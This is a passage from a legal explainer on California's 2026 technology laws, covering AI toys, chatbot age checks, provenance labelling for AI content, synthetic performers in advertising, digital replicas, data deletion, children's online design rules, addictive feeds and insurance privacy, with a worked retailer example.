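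A toy is a physical product that a company designs, markets or manufactures for play by children under 16. Marketing alone is enough, so a robot pet built for adults counts as a toy if its advertisements show ten-year-olds playing with it. A teddy bear with 20 recorded phrases isn't covered, because it doesn't adapt its answers. It is less clear whether a doll "includes" a chatbot that runs in a separate phone app, so a manufacturer that sells the two together is safer assuming that it does.

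The law makes no exception for existing stock. If the Ohio retailer has AI teddy bears left over from the holidays, it must stop selling them in its California stores by January 1 and move them out of the state, because the ban also covers holding them for sale.

Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, wanted to give lawmakers time to develop safety standards for these toys. His office's press release, *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, cites research in which AI toys discussed sexually explicit topics and told children where to find matches and knives. The enacted age limit is 16, though the press release gives it as 18 in one place and 16 in others.

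### Age checks and privacy

Child-safety advocates have wanted operators to do more to find out who uses their products. In a letter supporting SB 300, the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics argued that companies should not "avoid responsibility simply because they lack direct confirmation of a user's age". SB 1119 goes further than the pediatricians asked by requiring operators to either check users' ages or protect everyone from the start.

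In 2025, Newsom vetoed a stricter chatbot bill, AB 1064, because he feared that it could lead to a total ban on minors using these products. SB 1119 doesn't ban minors, but an operator that excludes them avoids the time limits, parental controls and audits. OpenAI supported SB 1119, saying that it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools" (quoted by Lecher). Other operators may decide that serving minors isn't worth the cost, and a small company could easily make that choice.

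How much privacy users lose depends on how they reach the chatbot. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji of the Electronic Privacy Information Center note that the Digital Age Assurance Act doesn't make users upload photographs of government identification. An app developer learns only the user's age bracket. But the bracket is based on the age someone entered when setting up the device, so a 12-year-old who claimed to be 30 gets the adult version.

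The proposed browser rules are harder to fool and more intrusive. An adult may have to submit to a face scan or show identification to avoid limits meant for children, and anyone who wants to discuss something private has good reason to object. SB 1119 restricts what operators do with children's information, but it has no rule of its own on how long they may keep an adult's scan or identification. An operator can reduce the privacy risk by using a cryptographic check where one is available. If it has to use a scan or a document, it should keep only the result.

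## Labelling AI-generated content and advertisements

The California AI Transparency Act, which SB 1000 and AB 2713 amended in 2026, requires AI providers to attach provenance data to the pictures, video and sound their systems produce. This data shows where a file came from and whether AI made or altered it. Large platforms must display it. SB 1050 requires a notice in advertisements that feature fictional people generated by AI, and SB 1111 requires consent for AI copies of real people.

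### The AI Transparency Act before 2026

The legislature passed the Act as SB 942 in 2024 and extended it with AB 853 in 2025. As California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) shows, it originally applied to AI providers whose systems had more than one million monthly visitors or users. These providers had three main duties:

- offer users a visible label that identifies content as AI-generated
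- embed a hidden, machine-readable disclosure in the content, giving the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier
- provide a free tool for checking whether the provider's own system made or altered a file

The duties cover images, video and audio, but not text. AB 853 postponed them from January 1 to August 2, 2026, a date that Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* says the state timed to coincide with the European Union's. It also gave duties to other companies, according to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025):

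| Who | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI providers | Visible and embedded disclosures, and a detection tool | August 2, 2026 |
| Large online platforms | Detect, display and preserve provenance data | January 1, 2027 |
| Sites that host AI systems for download | Do not knowingly offer a system that omits the required disclosures | January 1, 2027 |
| Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Embed the maker's name, the device and the time by default, and give users a choice | January 1, 2028, for devices first produced for sale in California from that date |

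### What SB 1000 changed

SB 1000 removed the one-million-user threshold and took effect immediately, on September 30, 2026, so the original version applied for only about two months. The chaptered text on CalMatters (2026) also changes what providers must disclose.

Providers no longer have to offer a visible label. *SB 1000 (Becker)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) quotes Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, as arguing that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, objected that visible labels are the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from. The objection is strongest for content that people see outside the large platforms. Someone who gets a fake photograph by email sees no warning and must already be suspicious to check it. Even then, each provider's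 tool only has to recognize content from its own system.

The embedded disclosure must now also state whether the system created or altered the content. A provider can omit the disclosure if its system made only a "minor modification", such as cropping, resizing, sharpening, changing the color or brightness, converting the file format or removing noise.

SB 1000 also narrowed the original Act's exemption for products that provided only video games, television, streaming, movies or interactive experiences that users hadn't generated, leaving only the video-game part. In its June analysis, the committee said the exemption would stay the same, so a media company that relied on it should read the final text.

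Until January 1, 2029, the Act does not apply to systems designed primarily as assistive technology, such as a voice generator for someone who can't speak. Disability Rights California had warned that labels could misrepresent such a person's own words as synthetic and reveal a disability. Falsely claiming that a system is assistive technology carries a penalty of $50,000 per violation, compared with the usual $5,000.

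### What a small provider must build

A company whose image generator has 500 users now needs the following:

1. **An embedded disclosure.** As far as is technically feasible, every image must carry the required details or a link to a permanent web page that gives them. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with" and must work with widely recognized industry standards.
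2. **A free verification tool.** Anyone must be able to upload a file or enter a web address and learn whether the company's system made or altered the content. The tool must also work without a visit to the company's website, for example through a programming interface. The company must collect feedback on how well it works.
3. **A licensing procedure.** The company must tell licensees about their duties under the Act. If it learns that an identifiable licensee has altered the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licensee's authorization or send a notice. If the licensee then fails to report back, or reports that it neither fixed the system nor stopped using it, the company must tell the Attorney General. It doesn't have to monitor licensees.

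Instead of building its own verification tool, the company may send users to another firm's tool if that tool meets the Act's requirements, can read the company's disclosures and is easy to find in the image generator.

Licences drafted in the summer may need changes. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes the earlier rule, under which a provider had 96 hours to revoke the licence and could not send a notice instead.

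A provider may not require, as a condition of using its AI system, more personal information than is strictly necessary to comply with the Act. Read literally, this stops a free image generator from requiring an email address, and it could even stop a paid one from requiring a card number. A court might well read the rule more narrowly, but a provider that requires an account for free use should have a good reason.

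The final text has no exemption for systems sold to businesses, although the trade group TechNet asked for one. A provider with only business customers could argue that its system isn't publicly accessible, but that argument is weak if those customers put it on their public websites. A provider whose system produces only text has nothing to embed. Read literally, the law still requires it to offer a verification tool, which would have nothing to check.

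### How provenance data works and how files lose it

Providers can attach provenance data as metadata, a watermark or both. Metadata is descriptive information stored with the content. A photograph's metadata might record the camera, the time and the place.

Ordinary metadata is easy to change, so providers can add a cryptographic signature. The Act doesn't name a standard, but the best-known one is Content Credentials, from an industry coalition called C2PA. It stores a signed record with a digital fingerprint calculated from the content. If someone alters the content, the fingerprint no longer matches. Editing software that supports the standard can add a new signed entry, which preserves the file's history.

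An invisible watermark is a slight change to the pixels or the sound that software can detect but people don't notice. It usually has room for only a short code, but the Act allows that code to point to a full record on the web.

Metadata is often lost by accident. A screenshot copies what is on the screen but not the original file's metadata. Platforms typically compress uploaded pictures into new files, which lose the metadata unless the software copies it across. A watermark is more likely to survive because it is part of the picture, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warns that screenshot tools, compression software and image editors can remove watermarks relatively easily.

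People can also fake a watermark by running a genuine photograph through an AI system that adds the watermark but changes nothing else. They can then post the photograph as if it were AI-generated.

A provider that uses only metadata will have trouble arguing that its disclosure is extraordinarily difficult to remove. Combining signed metadata with a watermark is safer. The words "technically feasible" should protect a provider that used good current methods but whose watermark still failed. They offer little protection to a provider that never tried watermarking.

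### What AB 2713 requires of large platforms

AB 2713 revised the platform duties before they began. From January 1, 2027, according to the chaptered text on GovBuddy, a large online platform must:

- detect any provenance data embedded in, attached to or otherwise associated with content
- show users whether that data identifies the content as made or substantially altered by AI, or as captured by a device such as a camera
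- name the AI system or device, where applicable, and show whether the content has a digital signature
- let users inspect the data on the platform, through a link or as a download

Where technically feasible, the platform also may not knowingly strip provenance data or digital signatures from content that people upload, distribute or download. AB 2713 added downloads to this ban. Once a platform has built the detection system the law requires, it will find it hard to claim it didn't know its compression software discards metadata. It can check for this by uploading a file with Content Credentials, downloading it and comparing the two copies.

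Under AB 853, a platform could let users download a copy of the content with its provenance data attached. California State Assembly's *AB 2713 (Wicks)* (2026) explains that a platform may now offer the data itself, in a format that people can't easily attach to unrelated content. This makes it harder to give a fake picture the history of a genuine one.

A platform can ignore provenance data that doesn't work with a widely adopted standard, and it doesn't have to display personal information or guess whether unlabelled content came from an AI system. Its interface should show "no provenance data found" rather than "not AI", since the data may have been lost.

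A messaging service counts as a large platform only if it passes the two-million-user threshold and lets users send content to more than 100 people at once. AB 2713's official digest still mentions the one-million-user threshold for AI providers because it describes the law as it stood before SB 1000.

### Advertisements with invented performers

SB 1050 requires a notice that consumers can see or hear, so embedded data does not satisfy it. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA sponsored the bill after the creator of Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", promoted her as a future film star, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026).

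A synthetic performer is a figure, voice or representation that someone creates at least partly with generative AI. It must give the realistic impression of a human performance, and it must not be recognizable as any identifiable person. An obvious cartoon doesn't qualify. According to GovBuddy, an advertisement "prominently includes" a synthetic performer who does any of the following:

- demonstrates or illustrates the product or service in the foreground
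- delivers the narration or the commercial message, on or off camera
- illustrates or reacts to the narration or message

The third category, which the summary in Greenspoon Marder's *New York Started It, California Looks to Be Next* omits, applies even when the AI-generated people are in the background. If a narrator praises a restaurant while AI-generated diners at the back nod and smile, the advertisement needs a notice because the diners are reacting to the message. AI-generated pedestrians who just walk past probably don't trigger the requirement.

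The law also seems to cover still images, because it defines an advertisement to include digital communications and "other representation", and a synthetic performance can be purely visual. However, the definition of an advertising medium ends by referring to "an audio or audiovisual advertisement", which leaves some doubt about print. Labelling a still image costs little and is the safer choice for an advertiser.

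#### The notice

The notice must closely follow one of two model phrases in the law, "this performance features a synthetic performer" or "no human performer is depicted". The second would be false in an advertisement that also shows a human actor. The notice must be hard to miss and easy to understand, but the law doesn't specify its type size, position or duration.

An audio-only advertisement with an AI-generated voice also needs a notice, and the advertiser should have it spoken. A cautious advertiser could follow an early draft of SB 1146, on AI-generated health workers in advertisements (CalMatters, *SB 1146*, 2026). It would have required a notice on screen throughout a video and a spoken notice at the beginning and end of an audio advertisement. The bill died in committee, so these rules are not mandatory.

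#### Exemptions and objections

SB 1050 exempts advertisements for films, games and other expressive works if the synthetic performer's use is consistent with its use in the work. It also exempts advertisements that use generative AI only to translate a human performer or provide accessibility features. Since January 1, 2026, a separate law has required real estate agents to disclose digitally altered pictures of property and link to the originals, according to Pillsbury.

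A coalition led by TechNet asked lawmakers to require a notice only when a synthetic performer was likely to deceive consumers about something material. It also asked for 30 days to correct mistakes and a $25,000 cap on penalties. Lawmakers added the "prominently" test and the accessibility exemption but adopted none of these three requests. An advertiser therefore can't defend itself by saying that nobody was misled about the product. The false advertising and unfair competition laws apply to violations.

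Broadcasters and platforms don't have to check advertisements in advance. Once they receive a court order against an advertisement and enough information to identify it, they must stop showing it in California as soon as is commercially reasonable and technically feasible. They must also stop accepting payment for it.

### How New York's law differs

New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, and it took effect on June 9, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026). It applies to any company whose advertisements reach consumers in the state, according to Crowell & Moring's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* (2026). The text in New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) differs from SB 1050 on these points:

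| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Generative AI | Generative AI or a software algorithm |
| When the notice is due | A synthetic performer appears prominently | A synthetic performer appears at all |
| Advertiser's knowledge | Not mentioned | Actual knowledge required |
| Audio-only advertisements | Covered | Exempt |
| Wording | Similar to one of two set phrases | Any conspicuous disclosure |
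| Media companies | Must act on a court order | Exempt |
| Penalty | Under existing advertising and competition laws | $1,000, then $5,000 for each later violation |

A company that wants one policy for both states should label every realistic synthetic performer, including background figures and people made with conventional computer animation. It should use California's wording and include a spoken notice in audio advertisements. Because SB 1050 doesn't mention whether the company knows that an advertisement contains a synthetic performer, the company should also require its agencies to report any they use.

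### AI copies of real people

Civil Code section 3344 already lets people sue a company that knowingly uses their name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness to sell something without prior consent. SB 1111 adds that a voice or likeness includes a digital replica. The definition on GovBuddy covers a highly realistic, computer-generated representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person. It applies if the person didn't actually perform, or if they did but someone materially altered "the fundamental character of the performance or appearance".

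Newsom vetoed SB 11, a broader bill on the same subject, in 2025. According to Pillsbury, the bill would also have required warnings on AI tools that create replicas. SB 1111 describes its change as a clarification, so a company shouldn't assume that it can freely copy people until January 1, 2027. A person who wins can recover the greater of $750 or their actual losses, plus the company's profits from the use and possibly punitive damages.

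SB 1111 also changes the rules for ordinary photographs of staff. Until now, if an employee's picture was incidental to an advertisement, the law presumed that an employer who used it without consent had not done so knowingly. SB 1111 removes that presumption. If the Ohio retailer's advertisement shows a cashier in the background, the retailer should get the cashier's consent even if it didn't use AI.

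Under new Penal Code section 540, the crime of false impersonation includes using a digital replica with intent to impersonate someone. Using a licensed replica in an advertisement is unlikely to qualify, but using a cloned voice to call customers and pose as the real person could.

#### What consent to obtain

Section 3344 requires consent before the use, and a parent or guardian must give it for a minor. It doesn't require a written document, but an advertiser will want one that covers:

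- creation of the replica, as well as its use
- the products, media, territory and dates
- what the replica will say and do, and who approves the script
- later edits, translations and transfers to other companies
- what happens to the replica when the contract ends

A general release for photographs and video is a poor substitute for a clause written specifically for digital replicas. AB 2602, a 2024 law, makes a contract's replica clause unenforceable if all three conditions are met: the replica would replace work the performer would otherwise have done in person, the clause doesn't describe the uses specifically enough, and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union representative. The safest contract is one that describes each use and is negotiated with the performer's lawyer or union representative. According to Technology Law, AB 2602 concerns whether such contracts are enforceable,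 while SB 1111 concerns unauthorized use.

### Three advertisements

Suppose the Ohio retailer plans three video advertisements for a winter coat, to run in California in January 2027.

#### An invented AI presenter

For example, a retailer's advertisement shows a realistic AI-generated woman wearing a coat and describing it. She is a synthetic performer and appears prominently, so the retailer must include the notice. If she does not resemble a real person, the retailer does not need anyone's consent.

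The retailer should still check the face and voice before publishing. If viewers would readily identify her as a particular actor, she does not count as a synthetic performer but may be a digital replica, and the retailer needs that actor's consent. Section 3344 applies only to knowing use, which may protect the retailer from liability for an accidental resemblance. That protection is much weaker if the prompt named the actor or the retailer keeps running the advertisement after a complaint.

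#### An AI copy of a real actor

If the retailer licenses a well-known actor's likeness and uses AI to generate the whole performance, it needs the actor's consent under section 3344. It doesn't need an SB 1050 notice, because viewers can recognize the actor. New York's law also excludes recognizable performers.

Neither law therefore requires the retailer to tell viewers that the actor never wore the coat. False advertising law still applies, so the replica shouldn't say "I wear it every day" unless the actor does. Viewers may still learn that the ad uses AI, because the AI provider must embed a disclosure and a large platform must display it.

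If the actor is so obscure that few viewers would recognize the copy, the retailer can't be sure which law applies, so it should get consent and include the notice.

#### A real actor retouched by AI

If an actor performs in front of a camera and the retailer uses generative AI to remove wrinkles and a stain on the coat, the result is not a digital replica, because the edits don't change the fundamental character of the performance. The retailer still needs ordinary consent to use the actor's likeness, but it doesn't need an SB 1050 notice, because the actor is recognizable.

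The AI tool's provider must embed a disclosure because removing wrinkles is not on the Act's list of minor modifications. Brightening the picture is on the list, so the provider could omit the disclosure if the tool did nothing else.

Heavier editing can change which rules apply. If AI makes the actor praise a different coat, the new performance is probably a digital replica, and the actor's consent to the original shoot may not cover it. If AI replaces the actor's face with an invented one, viewers no longer see an identifiable person, so the retailer must add the synthetic performer notice.

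## Handling personal data and services that children use

In September 2026, Newsom signed five laws that change how companies handle personal data or design services that children use. SB 923 and AB 883 give people more power to have data deleted, and AB 2561 stops software from reversing privacy settings. AB 2246 replaces a children's privacy law that courts had largely blocked, and AB 1709 bans addictive features for users under 16. All five take effect on January 1, 2027, though part of AB 883 starts six months later.

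### Deleting data from any source

Until now, the CCPA's right to deletion has covered only information that a business collected from the person making the request. If the business also bought an estimate of that person's income from a data broker, it could keep using the estimate after deleting everything else. SB 923 extends the right to information that a business collected "from or about the consumer", according to the chaptered text on CalMatters (2026).

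CalPrivacy sponsored the bill. Its announcement, *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights* (2026), describes the right as covering all "non-exempt" information, so the CCPA's existing exemptions still apply. For example, lawfully available government records are not personal information under the CCPA.

Online-only businesses that deal directly with consumers can currently accept requests by email alone. From January, SB 923 will require them to offer an online method as well, such as a web form or portal. Other businesses must already offer at least two methods, including a toll-free number, and must accept requests through their website if they have one.

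#### One request, step by step

Suppose the Ohio retailer buys a marketing file from a data broker every three months and adds it to its customer records. In February 2027, a customer in Fresno asks the retailer to delete everything it has about her. The retailer has her account details, a recent order for a coat with a written warranty, and the broker's estimates of her income and interests.

1. **Verify the request.** The retailer has 45 days to finish, including the time it spends confirming who she is. It can take another 45 days if reasonably necessary, but it must tell her within the first 45.
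2. **Identify what it may keep.** The CCPA lets the retailer keep what it reasonably needs to honor the warranty or comply with a legal obligation. It can't use those records for marketing.
3. **Delete the rest.** This now includes the broker's estimates. One exception allows internal uses that fit the context in which the consumer provided the information, but she never provided the estimates, so the retailer would have trouble relying on it.
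4. **Notify other companies.** The retailer must tell its service providers and contractors to delete her information. It must also notify any company to which it sold or shared the information, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.
5. **Keep a minimal record.** The retailer may keep a record of her request and the minimum data it needs to ensure that the purchased information stays deleted. Her name and email address might be enough, if the broker's files identify people that way.

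Without that last record, loading the next quarterly file would restore her profile. The retailer should check each new file against its deletion list before loading it. It can't use the list for anything else, such as emailing her to invite her back.

SB 923 doesn't specify how often to check incoming data or how long to keep the record, as Sourcepoint's *California’s 2027 Privacy Bills Explained (SB 923, SB 690, and AB 2561)* (2026) points out. A sensible policy is to keep the record for as long as the retailer buys files that might include her.

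A company with one deletion policy for the whole country may need to change it, because SB 923 doesn't let companies stop processing purchased data instead of deleting it. Sourcepoint, a vendor of consent software, counts 16 states that allow this.

The retailer doesn't have to tell the broker about the request, so the broker can keep selling the customer's profile until she contacts it directly or uses the state's deletion platform.

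### What changes for data brokers

A data broker is a business that knowingly collects and sells the personal information of people with whom it has no direct relationship. The retailer doesn't become one by buying data, but it could if it resold information about people who had never dealt with it.

California's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) lets a person ask every registered broker to delete their information with a single request. Since August 1, 2026, brokers have had to check the platform at least every 45 days. AB 883 shortens this to 30 days, or about 12 checks a year instead of eight. According to the text in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026), brokers must also do the following:

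- process each request within 30 days of receiving it
- treat a request they can't verify as an opt-out from the sale and sharing of that person's information, also within 30 days
- delete any new information about someone who has requested deletion at least every 30 days

If a broker "receives" a request only when it checks the platform, a request that arrives just after a check could still take nearly 60 days, compared with nearly 90 under the 45-day rules.

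The amended text applies the 30-day period "beginning August 1, 2026", but Newsom signed the bill weeks after that date. AB 883 has no provision making it effective immediately, so brokers should treat the change as starting on January 1, 2027.

#### Elected officials and judges

The final law has no faster deletion deadline for elected officials and judges, although several summaries describe one. Technology Law describes a 10-day deadline. The January version set a five-day deadline, according to California Assembly's *AB 883 (Lowenthal)* (2026), but the legislature removed it. Officials' requests now follow the same 30-day rules as everyone else's, as Public Citizen's *CA Assembly Passes Bills to Protect Public Officials* describes.

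Starting July 1, 2027, officials and judges will receive a notice that they can use the platform. From that date, the Attorney General, a county counsel or a city attorney can also sue on their behalf if a broker mishandles their information, and can seek actual damages, a court order and legal fees. A court can add punitive damages if the broker broke the rules willfully.

Officials must still submit their own requests, and AB 883 doesn't require the platform to identify them as officials. A broker therefore can't plan on giving their requests special attention and needs a process that works for everyone.

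Brokers also have duties that AB 883 does not change. From January 1, 2028, they must undergo an independent audit every three years. A 2025 law requires them to disclose whether they sold or shared data in the past year with a foreign actor, a government, law enforcement or a generative AI developer, according to Inside Privacy's *California Enacts New Privacy Laws*.

### Software that reverses a privacy setting

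AB 2561 prohibits an operating system or app from undoing a user's privacy setting without the user's consent. The Assembly approved the final version 79 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2561* (2026).

A privacy setting is any option in an app's privacy menu, or in a similarly labelled menu, that controls what happens to personal information. Sourcepoint notes that this includes options no law required the company to offer. If a customer turns off "personalized offers" in the retailer's app and an update in March 2027 turns them back on, the retailer has broken the law even if it never had to provide that option.

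The retailer may remove the switch if the change maintains or increases privacy protections. It could do so by ending personalized offers for everyone, but it could not make them mandatory. There are also exceptions for state and federal laws, court orders and subpoenas.

Consent has the same meaning as in the CCPA, so accepting the app's general terms does not count as consent to the change. The retailer should test each update by changing every privacy option from its default, installing the update and checking whether any of those settings changed.

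AB 2561 has no size threshold, so it covers small developers too. It sets no penalty of its own, but public prosecutors can sue over violations under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that other laws forbid.

### The veto of AB 1542 and the rules that remain

Sensitive personal information includes precise location, ethnicity, immigration status and the contents of emails and messages. AB 1542 would have prohibited businesses, service providers and contractors from selling this information to third parties or sharing it with them. In the CCPA, "sharing" means disclosing information for advertising that is based on a person's activity across different companies' services.

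The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1542* (2026) had two main exceptions. A company could disclose information when the consumer directed it to, and commercial credit reporting agencies could sell Social Security numbers to link people to businesses they owned.

Consumer Reports, which co-sponsored the bill, argued that such sales can lead to stalking, identity theft and price discrimination. Advertising companies wanted a veto. Their trade group, the Network Advertising Initiative, objected in its letter *AB 1542* (2026) that the ban would apply even when consumers had consented. This was mostly right, because the exception for disclosures that a consumer directs might not have covered someone who merely clicked "agree" when a company asked to sell their data.

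Newsom vetoed the bill on September 27. He called it a "categorical ban" and "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*. Those words suggest he objected to the ban's breadth rather than to any further limit on selling sensitive data.

The CCPA's existing rules therefore still apply:

- **Notice.** At or before collection, a business must disclose what sensitive information it collects, why, whether it sells or shares it, and how long it keeps it.
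- **Opt-out.** People can tell a business to stop selling or sharing their information. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection points out, this is the same right they have for less sensitive data.
- **Limits on use.** People can restrict a business to uses that an average consumer would expect from the product or service, plus a few others such as security. This right doesn't cover information that a business collects without the purpose of inferring characteristics about someone.
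- **Necessity.** Collection, use and sharing must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to a disclosed purpose.
- **Consent for children.** A business that knows someone is under 16 needs consent before selling or sharing their information. A parent must give it for a child under 13 (Civil Code section 1798.120).

The Ohio retailer could therefore still sell its adult app users' precise locations if it gave notice, honored opt-outs and completed the risk assessment that CalPrivacy's regulations require. It should expect more opt-outs in 2027. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji explain that, from January 1, browsers must support a signal that lets people opt out on every site they visit.

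### The new children's design law

AB 2246 repeals the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a 2022 law based partly on a British one, and replaces it with a revised version. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, had challenged the 2022 Act in federal court, and much of it never took effect.

#### Why the assessments went

The 2022 Act required companies to assess each online service for risks to children, including exposure to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce those risks. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give the state their opinions about which lawful speech might harm children, and pushed them to restrict that speech.

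In March 2026, the court left the assessment requirement blocked. It also kept the blocks on the Act's rules about data use and manipulative design because those rules were too vague, but lifted the blocks on the Act's coverage definition and age-estimation rule, according to ungovr's *California*.

The legislature responded by "omitting and recasting" the provisions the court had blocked (California Assembly, *AB 2246 (Wicks)*, 2026). The new law has no assessment requirement, and it replaces the ban on using data in ways "materially detrimental" to a child with more specific limits.

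Many companies will still have to write a risk assessment under the CCPA, because CalPrivacy's regulations treat personal information as sensitive if the business knows the person is under 16. The assessment covers privacy risks, so the company doesn't have to judge which content is harmful.

#### Which services the law covers

AB 2246 uses the CCPA's definition of a business, so it applies only to companies that meet the CCPA's thresholds. It covers their online services if children under 18 are likely to use them. According to the chaptered text on CalMatters (2026), signs of this include:

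- advertisements marketed to children
- games, cartoons, music or celebrities that appeal to children
- audience data or internal research showing a significant number of child users
- close similarity to another service that many children use

The text doesn't specify how many of these signs are enough. The law probably doesn't cover the Ohio retailer's ordinary shopping site, but a cartoon game in its app that awards coupons could bring the app under the law. The law doesn't cover the delivery or use of a physical product.

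A covered business must either use age signals from phones and computers to estimate the ages of child users or give every user the protections meant for children. Those protections include high-privacy default settings, clear language and an obvious signal when a parent or anyone else is tracking the child. The business generally can't profile children by default, collect information the service doesn't need or use a child's information for a new purpose. It also can't keep data from an age check longer than the check requires.

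#### What counts as reasonable steps

A covered business must take "reasonable steps" to prevent physical or financial harm to children, severe psychological or emotional harm, highly offensive intrusions on their privacy, and unlawful discrimination against them. The first two count only if they are reasonably foreseeable, and the law judges psychological harm by its effect on a reasonable child. SB 1119 requires companion-chatbot operators to assess much the same harms.

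AB 2246 doesn't define reasonable steps, though the Attorney General may adopt regulations that do. The law expressly doesn't require a business to monitor or remove other people's posts, restrict lawful speech or rank content in a particular way.

The duty therefore mostly concerns how a service works. If a game lets strangers message 11-year-olds, its operator could turn off those messages by default. If children keep making purchases by accident, the operator could add a confirmation screen or a spending limit. A company that learns of a problem from its own research and does nothing would struggle to argue that it acted reasonably.

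#### When a child can void a contract term

A child can void any provision of a contract, including the terms of service, that the child or a parent entered into "as a result of a design feature" of a covered service. California law already lets minors cancel many of their own contracts, so the bigger change is that a child can void a provision their parent accepted.

If a 15-year-old signs up for a year's subscription because a countdown timer in the app shows that the offer is about to end, the child can probably void the renewal clause, and perhaps a clause that sends disputes to private arbitration.

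The outcome is less clear without such pressure. The law doesn't define design features or require them to be unfair. Even a plain "sign up" button might qualify under a literal reading, though a court could well require a closer link between the design and the child's decision. Until a court decides, a company should remove countdowns and preselected purchases from sign-up pages that children use, and shouldn't rely on any single clause in its terms.

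The penalty is up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A careless default setting that affects 1,000 children could cost $5 million. Only the Attorney General and other public prosecutors can seek these penalties.

### Addictive features for users under 16

AB 1709 applies to any website or app that offers an addictive feature as a significant part of its service, however few users it has. The law lists two addictive features, autoplay and "addictive feeds", and lets the Attorney General add others (CalMatters, *AB 1709*, 2026). The legislature also criticized infinite scroll and notifications in its findings, but the ban doesn't yet cover them.

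An addictive feed recommends posts or videos from other users based on information linked to the user or device, such as viewing history. The platform can't select videos for a 15-year-old based on what they watched before, or start videos automatically. The 15-year-old can still see posts from accounts they follow, search for videos and exchange private messages.

Autoplay alone can make a service a covered platform, so the law is broader than Orrick's description of covered platforms as those with an addictive feed. A film-streaming service has no feed of users' posts, but it may be covered if it plays the next episode automatically. Its best argument against coverage would be that autoplay is not a significant part of the service.

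Websites where users only buy, sell or write reviews are exempt, as are feeds whose main purpose is cloud storage. The Ohio retailer can therefore keep its product reviews, but it may lose the exemption if it adds a personalized feed of customers' outfit videos.

#### Accounts and age checks

An earlier version of AB 1709 would have banned accounts for everyone under 16. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026) warned that courts would probably strike down that ban under the First Amendment. The legislature removed it, but the law's findings still refer to a "minimum age requirement for social media use".

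AB 1709 requires platforms to either offer users under 16 an account without addictive features or delete those users' accounts and the associated personal information. Deletion could destroy years of a child's photographs, so a platform should warn users first and let them download their files, though the law doesn't require either step.

AB 1709 works alongside a 2024 law, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, which covers everyone under 18:

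| User's age | Addictive feed | Autoplay |
|---|---|---|
| Under 16 | Banned, even with a parent's consent | Banned |
| 16 or 17 | Allowed with a parent's consent | Allowed |
| 18 or over | Allowed | Allowed |

A platform must verify every user's age, including adults', before giving them an addictive feature. As with companion chatbots, it must use the age signal from the user's device if it can, and otherwise the method in the 2024 law.

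Orrick notes that operating system makers have until July 1, 2027, to collect ages for devices set up before 2027. AB 1709 has no matching delay, so a platform may receive no age signal for many existing users in January. The platform should have the second method ready by then, or turn off addictive features for users whose age it can't verify.

Only the Attorney General and local public prosecutors can enforce AB 1709. Penalties reach $25,000 per affected minor for a negligent violation and $50,000 for a knowing one. The court must consider the platform's size, the severity and length of the violation, and any good-faith efforts to comply. AB 2 deals separately with platforms' liability for injuries to children.

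#### The e-Safety Advisory Commission

AB 1709 also creates a seven-member e-Safety Advisory Commission. The governor appoints four members, and the leaders of the two legislative houses and the Attorney General appoint one each. The commission will report on its work and recommend changes to the law every year. It can also advise on the accuracy and privacy of age checks, on harmful design features, and on how age restrictions affect different groups of young people.

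The commission can't make rules, investigate companies or impose penalties. An earlier draft required the Attorney General to consult it before adopting regulations, but the final law doesn't. The Attorney General's rulemaking matters more to platforms because it can add to the list of addictive features and change which services count as covered platforms.

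## Insurance companies, agents and their suppliers

SB 354 will replace California's 1980 insurance privacy law, the Insurance Information and Privacy Protection Act (IIPPA), on July 1, 2028. Insurers must keep following the IIPPA until then. Starting January 1, 2027, AB 1798 will restrict insurers' use of genetic tests. SB 1120, a 2024 law, already bars health insurers from letting software refuse medical care on its own.

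### Why insurance has its own privacy law

Insurers need more personal information than most businesses do, and customers often have little choice about providing it. Drivers must have car insurance, for example, and mortgage lenders usually require home insurance. According to the Assembly Committee on Insurance's *SB 354* (2026), agents, wholesalers, claims adjusters, outside service providers and regulators may handle this information between an application and a claim.

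The existing IIPPA requires insurers and agents to do the following:

- tell applicants and policyholders how they handle personal information
- let people see, correct and delete information about themselves
- explain a decision to refuse coverage or charge more, and identify the information behind it
- disclose personal information only for listed purposes, which include other companies' marketing if the customer has had a chance to opt out

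In 2020, voters passed Proposition 24, which expanded the CCPA and required CalPrivacy to apply it to insurers wherever it protects consumers better than the Insurance Code does. This left CalPrivacy and the Insurance Commissioner sharing responsibility for the same companies, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 354* (2026) called "an inevitable patchwork of jurisdiction". SB 354's supporters wanted to make insurance law stricter than the CCPA so that the Commissioner could take charge.

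### Who must comply with SB 354

SB 354 has no minimum size. According to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 354* (2026), it covers:

- insurers
- agents and brokers, which the law calls producers
- reinsurers, which insure other insurers
- surplus line insurers, which cover California risks through special brokers without a state license
- service providers that handle personal information for any of these companies

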